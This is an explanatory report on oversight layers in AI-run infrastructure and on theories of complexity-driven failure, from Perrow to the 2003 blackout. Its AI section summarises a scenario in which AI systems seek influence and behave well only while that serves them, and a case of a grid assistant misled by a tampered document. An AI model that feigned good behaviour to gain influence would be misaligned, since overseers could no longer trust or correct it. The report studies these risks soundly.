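# Complexity and failure risk in the oversight of AI-run infrastructure

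## AI in infrastructure and the layers that watch over it

Critical infrastructure means the systems a society cannot do without for long, such as energy, water, transport, communications, health care and finance. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey from the Australian science agency CSIRO, count a system as critical if losing it would seriously harm public safety, the economy, national security or essential services. These systems tend to combine old and new equipment, depend on one another in complicated ways, and tolerate failure badly. Their operators use both devices and people to detect problems and stop them.

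An oversight layer is any part of a system whose job is to watch, check, limit or stop another part, such as a fuse-like device on a power line or a supervisor with a screen. An AI component is a part whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of rules written by an engineer, such as a small classifier or a large language model. AI components are now used in power grids, air traffic management and cloud computing, and oversight layers have come with them. Each of those layers can itself fail, and engineers have long asked whether such layers make the whole system safer. Many of the best-documented failures relevant to that question involve automation without AI.

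### What the AI has authority to do

AI in infrastructure may advise operators, act on its own within limits, or maintain the software on which everything else runs.

On 21 September 2026 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began using SMART, an AI-supported platform that advises its staff on air traffic, around Washington, D.C. According to Ryan (2026), in *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool*, SMART combines about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths and controller staffing, to forecast congestion hours or days ahead. It does not control aircraft, and FAA staff must review its recommendations. Seven weeks later Broderick (2026), in *FAA turns to AI to cut delays and shorten flights nationwide*, reported that the FAA had taken its AI system nationwide.

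The California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which coordinates grid reliability for much of the western United States, uses AI to review requests to take lines and generators out of service. Analysts spend about 40 hours on a day's requests. Khuhro (2026), an executive at OATI, which supplies the software, reports in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* that a set of AI agents now makes a first pass over more than 500 requests in under eight minutes each night. During the pilot, two CAISO officials, Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan, wrote in *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management* that the AI would only advise and operators would keep the final decision. Even so, the first pass steers reviewers' attention toward the requests it flags, and a request without a flag may get less scrutiny than it used to.

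Swissgrid, which runs Switzerland's transmission grid, has given its AI more authority over a narrower job. Generation and consumption must match at every moment to hold the grid at 50 hertz. When they differ, Swissgrid activates control energy, which is reserve power it buys on a market. A tool called the Optimizer Autopilot now forecasts how much is needed, picks the cheapest offers and activates them automatically, while operators keep an overview and regularly check the results. According to Steiner's *Artificial intelligence in grid operations*, the tool began as decision support, but operators hardly used it, partly because it took up so much of their time. At one point Swissgrid brought interns into the control room to raise the usage rate. Between January and May 2025, the company put the autopilot into operation, which removed the human step, the slow part of the process.

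The third role, maintenance, is easy to overlook from outside. AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud division, announced on 31 March that its DevOps Agent was generally available. An AI agent is a language model that can take actions, such as running commands or changing settings, to reach a goal. This one investigates faults in customers' computer systems and proposes repairs, and since August it can also carry out repairs that an operator asks for. According to AWS's *What's new* (2026), the agent can only read by default, a customer has to enable actions that create or change anything, and the log links every action to the operator who approved it. A bank that rents its computing from such a cloud could have an AI agent repairing the systems it depends on, even if it uses no AI in its own operations room.

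### The layers around one component

An AI assistant in a grid control room could recommend ways to relieve an overloaded line, such as switching a connection, shifting generation between plants or discharging a battery. *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a use case that the industry has proposed. Today, engineers mostly explore the options by hand and verify them in simulation. Six oversight layers would surround the assistant.

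Input checks compare incoming measurements and records with one another and reject whatever is missing, impossible or out of date. They depend on sensors, communication lines and a list someone has made of impossible values. At a 2026 panel that Khuhro describes, Alex Anderson of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory warned that stale data can lead AI agents to give invalid answers and potentially cause cascading failures.

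An output monitor tests each recommendation the assistant makes. The obvious choice is the physics-based program that engineers already trust. It calculates the power flows that the proposed switching would produce, then repeats the calculation with each major line or generator removed in turn, to check whether the grid could survive losing any one of them. The program needs its own model of the grid, which somebody must update whenever a substation changes, and it may well use the same measurements as the assistant.

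Protective devices operate regardless of what the assistant recommends. A relay measures current and voltage at the equipment and opens a circuit breaker when they cross a set limit, often within a fraction of a second. It has its own sensors and firmware, and an engineer may have calculated its settings years ago for a grid that has since changed.

Alarms bring all this to the operator's attention through control-room software that has its own thresholds and message queues. AI is entering this layer too. EPRI (2026), the electricity industry's research institute, has a public demonstration of aLLarMa, which uses a language model to explain grid alarms. *Control Room of the Future* (Choi) presents an alarm tool with an on-premise AI model, funded by the US Department of Energy. The alarm layer may therefore contain an AI component that itself needs oversight.

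The human operator, whose presence some laws now require, works under time pressure and relies on information that the other layers put on screen. Mussi and colleagues define the "last time to decide" as the deadline minus the time an action needs to take effect. If an overloaded line will disconnect itself in 20 minutes and the remedy takes 12, the operator has 8 minutes to read the recommendation, test it and approve it, and every added check uses some of that time. In *Operator perspectives and attitudes to evolving tasks and tools*, Svensson, Borell and Osvalder (2026) questioned 15 Nordic grid operators, who regarded automation as essential but worried about reliability and stress, partly because of past experience with tool overload and outdated systems. The sample is small, but their complaint is to be expected in a control room that keeps adding tools without removing any.

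The regulator is furthest from the event and acts over months or years. The body that sets reliability standards for the North American grid has published a white paper on AI in real-time operations, which the American Public Power Association summarised. To understand a particular incident, regulators rely largely on utilities' records, which may be poor for AI. In *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, Wilden (2026) cites an expert who said that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why.

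### Missed detections and false trips

A missed detection happens when an oversight layer doesn't act when it should. A false trip happens when it acts when it shouldn't, for example by disconnecting healthy equipment. All six layers can fail in both ways.

| Layer | Missed detection | False trip |
|---|---|---|
| Input checks | An hour-old measurement passes as current | The check rejects a true reading because a storm has made it unusual |
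| Output monitor | An outdated grid model makes an unsafe plan look safe | An overcautious limit blocks the only remedy that would work in time |
| Protective devices | A relay set too high lets a line overheat | A relay treats heavy load as a fault and disconnects a sound line |
| Alarms | The alarm software stalls and the screen stays calm | Alarms about trivial events interrupt urgent work |
| Human operator | The operator approves a bad recommendation under time pressure | The operator rejects a good one out of distrust |
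| Regulator | An audit of paperwork passes over an unsafe practice | A rule holds back a tool that would have made the grid safer |

False trips can have mundane causes. Amazon's agent makes changes under a role with elevated permissions, and some actions that operators had requested failed because the role lacked required settings. AWS published a template with the right settings on 14 October 2026.

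Reducing missed detections tends to increase false trips, and vice versa. Most layers convert a situation to a score and act when the score passes a threshold, but the scores of safe and unsafe cases overlap. Suppose, with invented figures, that the output monitor sees 1,000 recommendations, 10 of them unsafe, and flags 7 of the unsafe ones and 20 of the safe ones. An engineer lowers the threshold to catch more, and the monitor now flags 9 unsafe recommendations and 100 safe ones. Misses fall from three to one, but the share of flags that mark a real danger falls from about one in four to about one in twelve. Operators who learn that most flags are false may start approving flagged recommendations without checking them, and so miss dangers the monitor had detected.

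A measurement that separates safe from unsafe more cleanly can lower both errors. Redundancy, or having more than one part able to do the same job, can also help. Suppose a relay misses one fault in 100. If two such relays are wired so that either can disconnect the line, a fault is missed only when both miss it, which happens one time in 10,000 if their failures are independent. However, false trips nearly double, since either relay can cause one. With three relays and a rule that two must agree, the line goes unprotected in about 3 faults out of 10,000 and false trips also become rare, but the voting mechanism can also fail.

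These figures depend heavily on the relays failing independently. In a common-cause failure, several redundant parts fail for the same reason, such as a faulty update or a wrong setting that an engineer copied from one relay to the next. If just a tenth of each relay's misses have a cause that affects both relays at once, the second relay still prevents most of the misses, but the pair misses about 11 faults in 10,000 instead of the 1 calculated for independent relays.

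AI adds its own shared causes of failure. Thapa and colleagues point out that organisations which look independent may rely on the same model, software library or update channel, so that one upstream compromise reaches all of them. Shared data can cause a similar problem within a single organisation. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *MODERN SKIES* (2026), SMART is part of a new data system that will bring the FAA's critical information together on one platform. This saves staff a lot of searching through separate screens and spreadsheets, but unless the FAA keeps a separate source, reviewers will check SMART's advice against the same data that produced it.

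The CSIRO survey uses five "risk dynamics" to trace such trouble through a system: new capabilities for attackers and defenders, infiltration through data and suppliers, propagation from one system to another, loss of effective control, and strain on the capacity to respond. In its worked example, which involves a grid assistant much like the one above, no single layer has to break outright. An attacker tampers with a document that the assistant consults. The assistant recommends an unsafe but plausible switching action, and a tired operator accepts it because it looks consistent with procedure. Other tools then reuse the same false information, which slows the recovery.

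The framework also includes "protective system paradoxes", in which automated protection amplifies an unstable control action. This is close to the idea that oversight can cause failures, but the evidence here is thin. Of the 226 sources that Thapa and colleagues kept, 157 concern new capabilities and only 23 concern propagation, the heading that covers these paradoxes. They attribute the gap to the difficulty of observing AI-driven cascades between sectors. They also focus on security, so they discuss accidents only where these relate to it.

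### Why interactions outgrow parts

Such chains are hard to foresee partly because the number of possible pairs of parts grows faster than the number of parts. A system of n parts has n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, so ten parts have 45 and twenty have 190. Adding one monitor to a system of ten parts adds ten pairs.

Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* reports that OATI expects the platform it built for CAISO to eventually hold hundreds of agents. The company planned to test each agent independently, then run them in parallel, then integrate them step by step. With 200 agents, the independent stage would require 200 sets of tests, but there would be 19,900 possible pairs of agents to test together.

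Hardly any real system has that many interactions. The figure of 45 for ten parts is an upper bound, reached only if every part can affect every other, and engineers work hard to prevent that. Parts that share no data, power supply, hardware or staff have few ways to disturb each other. If all communication among ten parts passes through one of them, a hub, there are only nine links. Many of the interactions that do exist are harmless. Still, a low count can understate the risk, because a hub is a shared cause of failure for everything attached to it, a wiring diagram shows only the links that somebody intended, and counting pairs leaves out effects that need three parts at once.

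The invented monitor shows roughly when an added layer removes more risk than it adds. Let H be the harm from one unsafe recommendation that gets through, C the harm from one false trip, and N the harm from any new failures the monitor introduces. With the lower threshold, the monitor is worth having if 9H is greater than 100C + N. Lowering the threshold caught two more unsafe recommendations but caused 80 more false trips, so it was worth doing only if H is more than 40 times C.

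That condition is easy to meet for a monitor that takes an operator three minutes of rereading and might prevent a blackout. It may not be easy for a relay, because a false trip disconnects a sound line and pushes its load onto neighbouring lines, which can itself start a blackout. Engineers can estimate H and C from experience, but N is much harder to estimate because it includes failures that appear only when the new layer interacts with the old ones in ways nobody planned. In his normal accident theory, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that such accidents are inevitable in certain systems.

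## Theories that trace failure to complexity

Perrow developed his theory after a reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, partly melted down in 1979. Investigators at the time mostly put accidents down to a broken part or an operator's mistake, and recommended better parts, more training and more safeguards. Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that this approach fails in some systems because each safeguard adds complexity and can create new kinds of accident. He called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the system's design, though they may be rare, and care alone won't rule them out.

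If Perrow is right, the harm from new failures that a monitor introduces (N in the calculation above) may be largest in the systems that seem to need monitors most. Researchers have argued about this for four decades, but few have tried to test it.

### Two properties and four kinds of system

A system has interactive complexity when its parts can affect one another outside the planned sequence, in ways that are hard to foresee. Perrow's 2001 encyclopedia entry, *Accidents, Normal*, contrasts a chemical plant with an assembly line. The plant uses waste heat from one stage to warm an earlier or later one, so a fault can show up somewhere that looks unrelated. When a machine halfway down an assembly line breaks, the line stops there and everyone can see why. Perrow calls these simpler systems linear. Other signs of complexity include closely packed equipment, feedback loops, and instruments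 that give operators only indirect information.

A tightly coupled system has little slack. Its steps cannot be delayed or reordered, and its only spare capacity is what the designers built in. A university is loosely coupled, because someone can stand in for an absent teacher and a dean can delay or retract a bad decision.

Complexity produces an event that nobody expected, and tight coupling leaves no time to work out what it is. Perrow sorted systems by both properties:

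| | Mostly linear | Interactively complex |
|---|---|---|
| Tightly coupled | Dams, power grids, rail transport: one failed part can do great damage, but people can usually see what failed | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft, space missions: small failures can combine faster than anyone can understand them |
| Loosely coupled | Assembly lines, most manufacturing, the post office: failures are visible and there is time to fix them | Universities, large government agencies: surprises are common, but so are ways round them |

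Systems that are both complex and tightly coupled are most prone to normal accidents, which Perrow also calls system accidents. He distinguishes them from component failure accidents, in which a part or a person fails and the damage follows in a comprehensible way. Component failure accidents are far more common, and he considers them preventable.

Perrow placed the systems on this chart by judgment rather than measurement. He put power grids on the linear side, which implies that big blackouts should mostly be component failures. But he drew the chart long before networked software ran the grid, and a system's position can change. Air traffic control, for instance, became more loosely coupled once separation rules and narrow routes were technically feasible.

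The two properties also make conflicting demands on whoever is in charge. Tight coupling requires fast, central decisions, whereas complexity requires decisions by the people closest to the equipment, who are most likely to understand an unusual combination of faults. Perrow thought that only an expensive redesign could resolve this conflict. Two of the most common oversight layers each meet only one of these demands. Automatic recovery is fast but follows a fixed plan, while human approval allows for interpretation but takes time.

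### Three Mile Island

The reactor at Three Mile Island used pressurised water to carry heat away from its core, and a relief valve opened if the pressure rose too far. Perrow's *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981) traces the accident to a faulty check valve that probably let water into the wrong system. The relief valve then stuck open and coolant escaped. An indicator in the control room showed the relief valve as closed because it registered only the signal sent to close the valve, not its position.

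As coolant drained away, pressure fell in the core but rose in the pressurizer. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, no instrument showed the coolant level in the core, so the operators inferred it from the pressurizer level, which was high. Emergency pumps had automatically started injecting more water, but the operators cut them back because they feared that the pressurizer would fill completely and be damaged. About half the core melted. The NRC still ranks the accident as the most serious at a US commercial nuclear plant, although the small radioactive releases had no detectable health effects.

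Most of the plant's oversight layers played some part in this. So many alarms were sounding that the operators had to turn some off. At one point the computer's printed log ran an hour and a half late. A supervisor did not trust a backup cooling system because it was so prone to leaks, and vented radioactive gas instead. The automatic injection worked, but the operators overrode it because of misleading instrument readings.

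Perrow counts four failures and argues that the operators could easily have handled any one of them separately. Three had happened before. The fourth was in a new safety device, apparently the valve indicator, which the plant had added after the same valve failed earlier. The operators also had very little time, because the steam generators in this type of reactor could boil dry in two or three minutes, compared with 15 or 30 in other firms' designs. In return, the design let the reactor keep running when its turbine shut down, which saved the owner money.

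In *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?* (2001), Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist of industrial accidents, rejects this reading and argues that management failures explain the accident, especially failures to pass on information. Much of the evidence for this is in Perrow's own article. The same kind of relief valve had failed at least eleven times at other plants. In September 1977, one stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators cut back the emergency injection, as the operators at Three Mile Island later did. But the Davis-Besse reactor was running at only 9% of capacity, and they found the fault in time. An engineer from the manufacturer investigated and wrote a memo recommending a warning to every plant with this equipment. His colleagues passed the memo around the company for months and had still not sent the warning when the core at Three Mile Island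 melted.

Perrow replies that warnings like this stand out only in hindsight. Utilities were sending some 2,000 event reports a year to the regulator, which had no reasonable system for analysing them. Some of the manufacturer's experts also thought the memo's advice was dangerous. After the accident the company issued new instructions. These proved dangerous at another plant within months, and the company returned to something close to the old ones.

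That last detail strongly supports Perrow's theory, since it suggests that no simple instruction would have been safe in every case. His argument about hindsight is less convincing, because an earlier incident at Davis-Besse involved the same valve, the same misleading pressure readings and the same operator mistake, and someone had documented all of it. Three Mile Island seems to have been a real interaction of small failures, but a better-run industry would probably have caught it, so it is an awkward model case for a theory of unavoidable accidents.

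### Safety devices and redundancy as causes

Perrow's claim that safety devices can cause accidents is better supported. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) repeats one of his examples, the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan. In 1966 a piece of zirconium installed there as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. Tests of a new safety system also helped cause the Chernobyl meltdown, although Perrow does not class it as a normal accident, because the people involved made large and avoidable mistakes. Such examples show that a safeguard can cause an accident without any subtle interaction, but they cannot show how often this happens or how many accidents the same kinds of device prevented.

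Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studied near misses in the US nuclear weapons system, applied the argument to redundancy. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (Sagan, 2004), he asked whether more guards would make nuclear sites safer and described three ways they might not.

The first is common-mode error, which covers common-cause failures and also cases where an added part brings down the whole. Dulac and colleagues describe an airliner that lost oil pressure in all three engines at once because mechanics had left the same seals off each one. Every extra guard is also a possible malicious insider. Suppose, with invented figures, that an outside attack is certain, that each guard independently has a 50% chance of stopping it, and that each has a 1% chance of being an insider who is sure to succeed. The risk of loss is about 50% with one guard, falls to a minimum of about 7% with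 six, and rises to nearly 10% with ten.

Sagan calls the second social shirking: people make less effort when they know that others are watching too. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, agrees that it is wrong to treat guards like technical components that do not affect each other's performance. He adds that the problem arises in deciding how many people to assign to any safety-critical task. Requiring a second approver for a risky change to a computer system would raise the same problem if each approver assumed that the other had read the change properly.

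The third, overcompensation, means taking more risk because a backup exists. The space shuttle *Challenger* had two rubber seals at each joint of its boosters, and the cold weather affected both. Dulac and colleagues write that the second seal helped persuade managers that the shuttle would survive a launch in cold weather even if the first seal failed.

Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated adding guards to a simple security system. The results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses, including the one about common-mode error. Such a simulation can confirm that the reasoning is internally consistent, but its results depend on what the modeller assumed about guards. None of the three mechanisms requires interactive complexity. Mechanics can forget the same seal on three very simple engines, so Sagan could be right about redundancy even if Perrow were wrong about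 complexity.

### Organisations that seemed to avoid accidents

In the 1980s and 1990s another group of researchers, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Karl Weick, studied organisations that did dangerous work with few accidents, which they called high reliability organisations. Their examples included two US aircraft carriers, air traffic control, electricity grid operators and firefighting teams. They credited the good safety record to four things: agreement that safety matters as much as performance, authority for people on the spot within a clear chain of command, constant learning from near misses, and a lot of redundancy. On a carrier, even the lowest-ranking seaman can abort a landing, and at least three people share control over how the gear that stops the aircraft is set. If these researchers are right, overlapping oversight works, and a well-run organisation can combine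 central control with local decision-making.

Dulac and colleagues accept that these organisations are careful but deny that the organisations contradict Perrow's theory. They argue that air traffic control is safe because its designers deliberately loosened the coupling, dividing the sky into sectors with few connections between them and keeping aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake. An aircraft carrier also has slack in peacetime, when it can delay or divert its aircraft. The high reliability researchers had themselves described people who knew almost everything technical about their work. Interactive complexity is by definition a lack of such knowledge, so the work they described had little of it. Unfortunately, Dulac and colleagues argue this in detail for air traffic and carriers but hardly at all for grid management, the case most relevant to infrastructure.

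Critics also object to Roberts's definition of a highly reliable organisation as one that could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times but did not. They argue that almost any hazardous organisation still in business would qualify. Sagan compared normal accident theory and high reliability theory against accidents and near misses in the nuclear weapons system and, according to Perrow, found high reliability theory inadequate.

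Perrow started from accidents and the high reliability researchers from organizations with good safety records. Each sample suited the side that chose it, and neither can be used to estimate what share of complex, tightly coupled systems fail. The two positions are compatible if redundancy helps in systems with slack and does more harm in systems without it. Dulac and colleagues reach roughly this conclusion, which seems the most reasonable one.

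### Accidents as failures of control

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, thinks Perrow identified the right properties but drew too gloomy a conclusion from them. With Dulac and Marais, she argues that redundancy is the only engineering remedy he considers, and that engineers have better ones, many of which simplify the system. They can replace a hazardous material with a harmless one, separate parts that don't need to interact, or shape connectors so that nobody can plug them in wrongly. The criticism is a little unfair to Perrow's later work. In *Organizing to Reduce the Vulnerabilities of Complexity* (1999), he recommended splitting systems into units joined by monitored links, despite the loss of efficiency.

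The theories disagree more deeply about whether an accident requires any part to fail. As the *Mars Polar Lander* descended in 1999, its legs unfolded and caused a sensor to send a brief false signal. The software took the signal to mean that the craft had landed and shut down the engines while it was still in the air. Every part behaved as specified. A second copy of the software would have made the same decision, so redundancy would not have helped.

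Leveson's alternative, STAMP, treats safety as a problem of control. The designer starts from constraints, such as "the engines stay on until the craft reaches the surface", and asks which controller enforces each one and what feedback that controller gets. Controllers form a hierarchy from the machine up through managers and regulators to the legislature. An accident happens when some level fails to enforce a constraint, whether or not a component broke.

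Every controller, human or automatic, also needs an adequate model of what it controls. At Three Mile Island the operators' model of the reactor was wrong because the indicator and the pressure readings were misleading. A person supervising an automatic controller needs a model of the process, the automation and how the two connect, so each automatic layer adds to what the supervisor has to understand. This resembles Ashby's law, the cybernetic principle that a controller needs at least as many possible responses as there are disturbances to counter.

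The control view also explains accidents that follow the removal of oversight. In Walkerton, Ontario, contaminated drinking water made 2,400 people ill and killed seven after the province removed a simple layer of oversight. It had closed a government laboratory that tested water, and the private laboratories that replaced it had no duty to report contamination to the responsible ministries.

This method has obvious advantages for designers over Perrow's advice to redesign or abandon dangerous systems. It has a weakness as an explanation, because after any accident an investigator can name a constraint that somebody failed to enforce. It is therefore difficult to imagine an accident that would count against the theory. Dulac and colleagues' evidence consists of accidents analysed afterwards.

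### Attempts at a test

Hopkins makes a similar complaint about Perrow in *The limits of normal accident theory*, calling his concepts ill-defined and saying the theory applies to only a very small category of accidents. Perrow's own usage supports the first point. In his 1981 article he wrote of parts that are "highly interactive, or 'tightly coupled'", as if the two properties were one. His 2001 entry lists the air transport system, including traffic control, among the complex and tightly coupled systems, while Dulac and colleagues say air traffic control is neither. Perrow largely concedes the second point. In the 2001 entry he says *Challenger*, Chernobyl, the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill and the gas leak at Bhopal in India, which killed at least 4,000 people, were all avoidable and not system accidents.

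Silvast and Kelman (2013), in *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?*, conclude that the perspective does not appear to be falsifiable, for two reasons. First, a long period without a normal accident never rules out a later one. Second, whether an accident counts as normal depends on where the analyst draws the system's boundary, since a wider boundary includes more parts that might have interacted. They still think engineers should learn the theory, because society keeps building the kind of systems it describes as though it were false.

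Frederick Wolf made the most direct attempt to test normal accident theory. His *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001) notes that there had been very few tests since 1984. His follow-up, *Normal accident theory validated* (2002), examined 70 US oil refineries from 1993 to 1997. Wolf measured reliability by accidental releases of hazardous substances and compared it with the resources available to each refinery. The relationship was statistically significant (p = .01), which means that chance alone would produce one at least as strong in about one in a hundred such samples. Wolf suggests that tight coupling may come from a plant's budget as well as its chemistry, because managers who are short of money run the plant with less slack.

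This is useful evidence that money matters, but a weak test of Perrow's theory. A refinery short of money probably puts off maintenance, and worn pipes leak without any complex interaction. Accidental releases include many ordinary leaks, whereas the theory concerns rare combinations of failures. The p-value also does not show how large the effect was. *Resource Availability, Commitment and Environmental Reliability & Safety*, a related paper on a sample of the same size and period, found the same relationship while controlling for complexity and coupling. If those controls worked, resources affected safety for reasons other than complexity and coupling, which is closer to Hopkins's explanation than to Perrow's.

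Perrow's one seemingly testable forecast, made in 1981, was that the United States would have about sixteen more serious nuclear accidents or near accidents within five years. No accident there has since matched Three Mile Island, but he did not define a near accident, so nobody can be sure whether he was wrong. He later argued that catastrophes need bad luck as well as a bad system, which is a fair point but makes his theory even harder to refute. After Bhopal, the US government counted 17 domestic chemical releases in 20 years with the same catastrophic potential, but the other conditions for a disaster were absent each time.

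The turn of the year 2000 came closer to a natural experiment. Programmers had feared that computers storing years as two digits would fail at the same time, and many did fail, including cash machines, traffic lights and systems at power plants. Perrow reported that the failures stayed isolated, and concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than he and many others had thought. The test was not clean, because organisations had spent years repairing their systems beforehand. Perrow still treated the result as evidence against his own view, and suggested that normal accident theory suits single systems, such as a reactor or an aircraft, better than whole economies, where people find unplanned ways round a failure.

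### Normal accidents and AI

Writers on AI have mostly taken up the idea that failures spread through connections. Matthijs Maas, a scholar of AI governance, argued in *Regulating for "Normal AI Accidents"* (2018) that even narrow AI applications often belong to opaque, tightly coupled networks in competitive settings, where errors could cascade quickly and be hard to detect in time. Maas's extension of Perrow's two properties to AI is plausible, since opacity makes interactions harder to foresee and automatic action removes slack, but any flaws in Perrow's theory also apply to Maas's argument.

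Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described a more extreme possibility in *What failure looks like* (2019). In his scenario, society gradually hands so much work to automated systems that it could no longer recover if many of them failed together. Then a shock such as a war or a cyberattack pushes some systems into conditions unlike those they were trained on. Those systems misbehave, which worsens the disturbance and pushes more systems into unfamiliar conditions. Some of the AI systems have also learned to seek influence, and they behave well only as long as doing so serves that goal.

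Christiano's argument about incentives and training includes no data. In his scenario, many systems fail because they share a weakness, whereas in Perrow's normal accidents, small, unrelated failures happen to combine. The remedies also conflict, because diversity, or building redundant parts differently, protects against a shared weakness but gives operators more kinds of parts to understand and more kinds of interaction to foresee.

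Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, draw less on Perrow than on the study of complex systems in physics and biology. Like the CSIRO survey, they warn that a defect in a widely shared model can affect everything that relies on it. They imagine an AI system controlling the water that cools the data centres AI runs on, so a single fault could spread much further. They recommend that governments act early, before the evidence is complete, keep adjusting their rules, and set risk thresholds suited to complex systems.

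Kolt and colleagues support the general mechanism with research on network failures, such as power cuts that cause internet outages and then further power cuts. Their evidence about AI itself is narrower and includes findings that models which produce insecure code tend to misbehave in unrelated ways. Their examples of AI in infrastructure are hypothetical. They accept that manual oversight may not work at the necessary scale, and that automated oversight may become necessary despite its shortcomings. By Perrow's reasoning, automated oversight adds to the problem, and Kolt and colleagues themselves warn of feedback loops when AI models evaluate other AI models.

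Two more recent papers return to the role of organisations. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, call it a misconception that disasters like Three Mile Island come from unforeseeable interactions. They argue that people knew of the hazards and failed to act, and that AI developers show the same habits. Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, describe how organisations come to accept a growing risk because nothing has gone wrong yet. They see this explanation as complementing Perrow's.

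Barkett and colleagues include the Boeing 737 MAX crashes among their three disasters. Software meant to correct the aircraft's handling pushed the nose down because a single sensor gave it faulty data. The software contained no AI. This protective automation caused the kind of disaster it should have helped to prevent, but any engineer can recognise dependence on one sensor as a hazard beforehand. Barkett and colleagues chose the three disasters for the quality of their records, and acknowledge that these cases cannot show how often such drift ends in failure. Perrow had likewise complained that accident investigators rarely look at plants with the same faults and no accident.

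### What would count for or against Perrow

An analyst has to fix the boundary of the system before judging a case, or Silvast and Kelman's objection applies. With that done, most of the disagreement comes down to things that a good incident report can establish:

| Evidence | For normal accident theory | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Several small failures, each manageable alone, combined | One fault was enough to explain the damage |
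| Prior knowledge | Nobody had described the combination, or the warning looked like thousands of others | Someone with the power to act had a specific warning |
| Understanding | Competent operators misread the event because of what their instruments showed | Operators soon understood it and lacked only tools, staff or authority |
| Oversight layers | A layer worked as designed and made things worse by interacting with another | A layer was absent or broken, or a working layer contained the failure |
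| Remedy | An added safeguard led to a new kind of failure | A simple fix ended the problem without side effects |

Evidence for Sagan's mechanisms would be a single cause that disabled both the main part and its backup, reviewers who each relied on the other, or an operator who took a risk because a backup existed. Evidence for Christiano's scenario would be automated systems in separate organisations failing in the same shock, with people unable to take over by hand.

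A single incident cannot show how much oversight is too much, because incident records include only cases where something went wrong. Answering that question would require comparing similar systems that are equally well managed and funded but have different numbers of oversight layers. If Perrow is right, adding layers to the complex, tightly coupled systems should at some point make serious failures more frequent.

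## Power grid failures of alarms and protective relays

On the afternoon of 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario lost power. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), the blackout cut off 61,800 megawatts (MW) of demand, cost the United States between $4 billion and $10 billion, and lasted four days in some places. Investigators had recordings of control-room phone calls and data from relays and computers, so they could establish what most of the oversight layers were doing as the grid failed. AI had no part in the blackout; the alarms and relays followed rules that engineers had written, as did the protective devices in the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal.

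### Alarms that stopped without notice

The trouble began at FirstEnergy, a utility serving northern Ohio, including Cleveland and Akron. Its operators monitored the grid with an energy management system, which collects measurements from substations and raises an alarm when a breaker opens or a reading crosses a limit. A regional coordinator, the Midwest ISO (MISO), monitored the wider area with a computer model of the grid. Both systems were impaired for most of the afternoon.

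| Time (Eastern) | On the grid | In the oversight layers |
|---|---|---|
| 12:15 | | MISO's grid model stops giving usable results |
| 13:31 | A 597 MW generator near Cleveland disconnects | FirstEnergy does not simulate what a further loss would do |
| 14:14 | | FirstEnergy receives its last valid alarm |
| 14:41 | | The server running the alarm program fails and a backup takes over |
| 14:54 | | The backup server fails |
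| 15:05 | A high-voltage line touches a tree and disconnects | FirstEnergy's operators get no alarm |
| 15:32 | A second line touches a tree | Still no alarm |
| 15:41 | A third line touches a tree | A minute later, an operator tells the IT staff that nothing is updating |
| 16:04 | | MISO's model is fully back in operation |
| 16:05:57 | A relay disconnects the Sammis–Star line and the cascade begins | |
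| 16:13 | More than 508 generating units are down | |

MISO's model failed because it still showed an out-of-service line as connected, so its results did not match the measurements. An analyst corrected this by about 13:00, but while investigating he had switched off the timer that reran the model every five minutes, and he went to lunch without switching it back on. By the time someone noticed, at about 14:40, another line had failed in southern Ohio, and the model had no automatic link to that line's status either. An operator mistakenly said the line was working, which delayed the engineer by another 20 minutes. The loss of this line mattered only because it disabled the model. The Task Force found that it had no significant electrical effect on FirstEnergy's grid.

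FirstEnergy's alarm program stalled while processing an alarm, and new events accumulated until they overflowed the memory set aside for them. The rest of the system kept collecting correct measurements, so operators could have checked the displays by hand, though slowly, if they had known that the alarms had failed. They did not know, and the alarm system had no alarm for its own failure, although such systems can include one.

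The backup server then took over every program from the failed machine, as designed, including the alarm program in its stalled state, and failed 13 minutes later. This was a common-cause failure. A standby server protects against broken hardware, but it could have protected against this fault only by starting the alarm program from scratch or running different software. With both servers down, screens that normally refreshed every one to three seconds took up to 59 seconds. Pens on the control room's paper charts kept drawing the last valid reading as a flat line.

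Each server failure automatically paged FirstEnergy's IT staff, but they did not tell the control room. By 15:08 they had restarted the main server, and its diagnostics confirmed that all the expected processes were running. The alarm program was running but producing no alarms, and the IT staff did not check with the operators who would have noticed. When an operator finally reported the problem at 15:42 ("I think we've got something seriously sick"), they discussed restarting the whole system but decided against it, because a restart would have left the operators with even less information during an emergency. A full restart fixed the alarms early the next morning.

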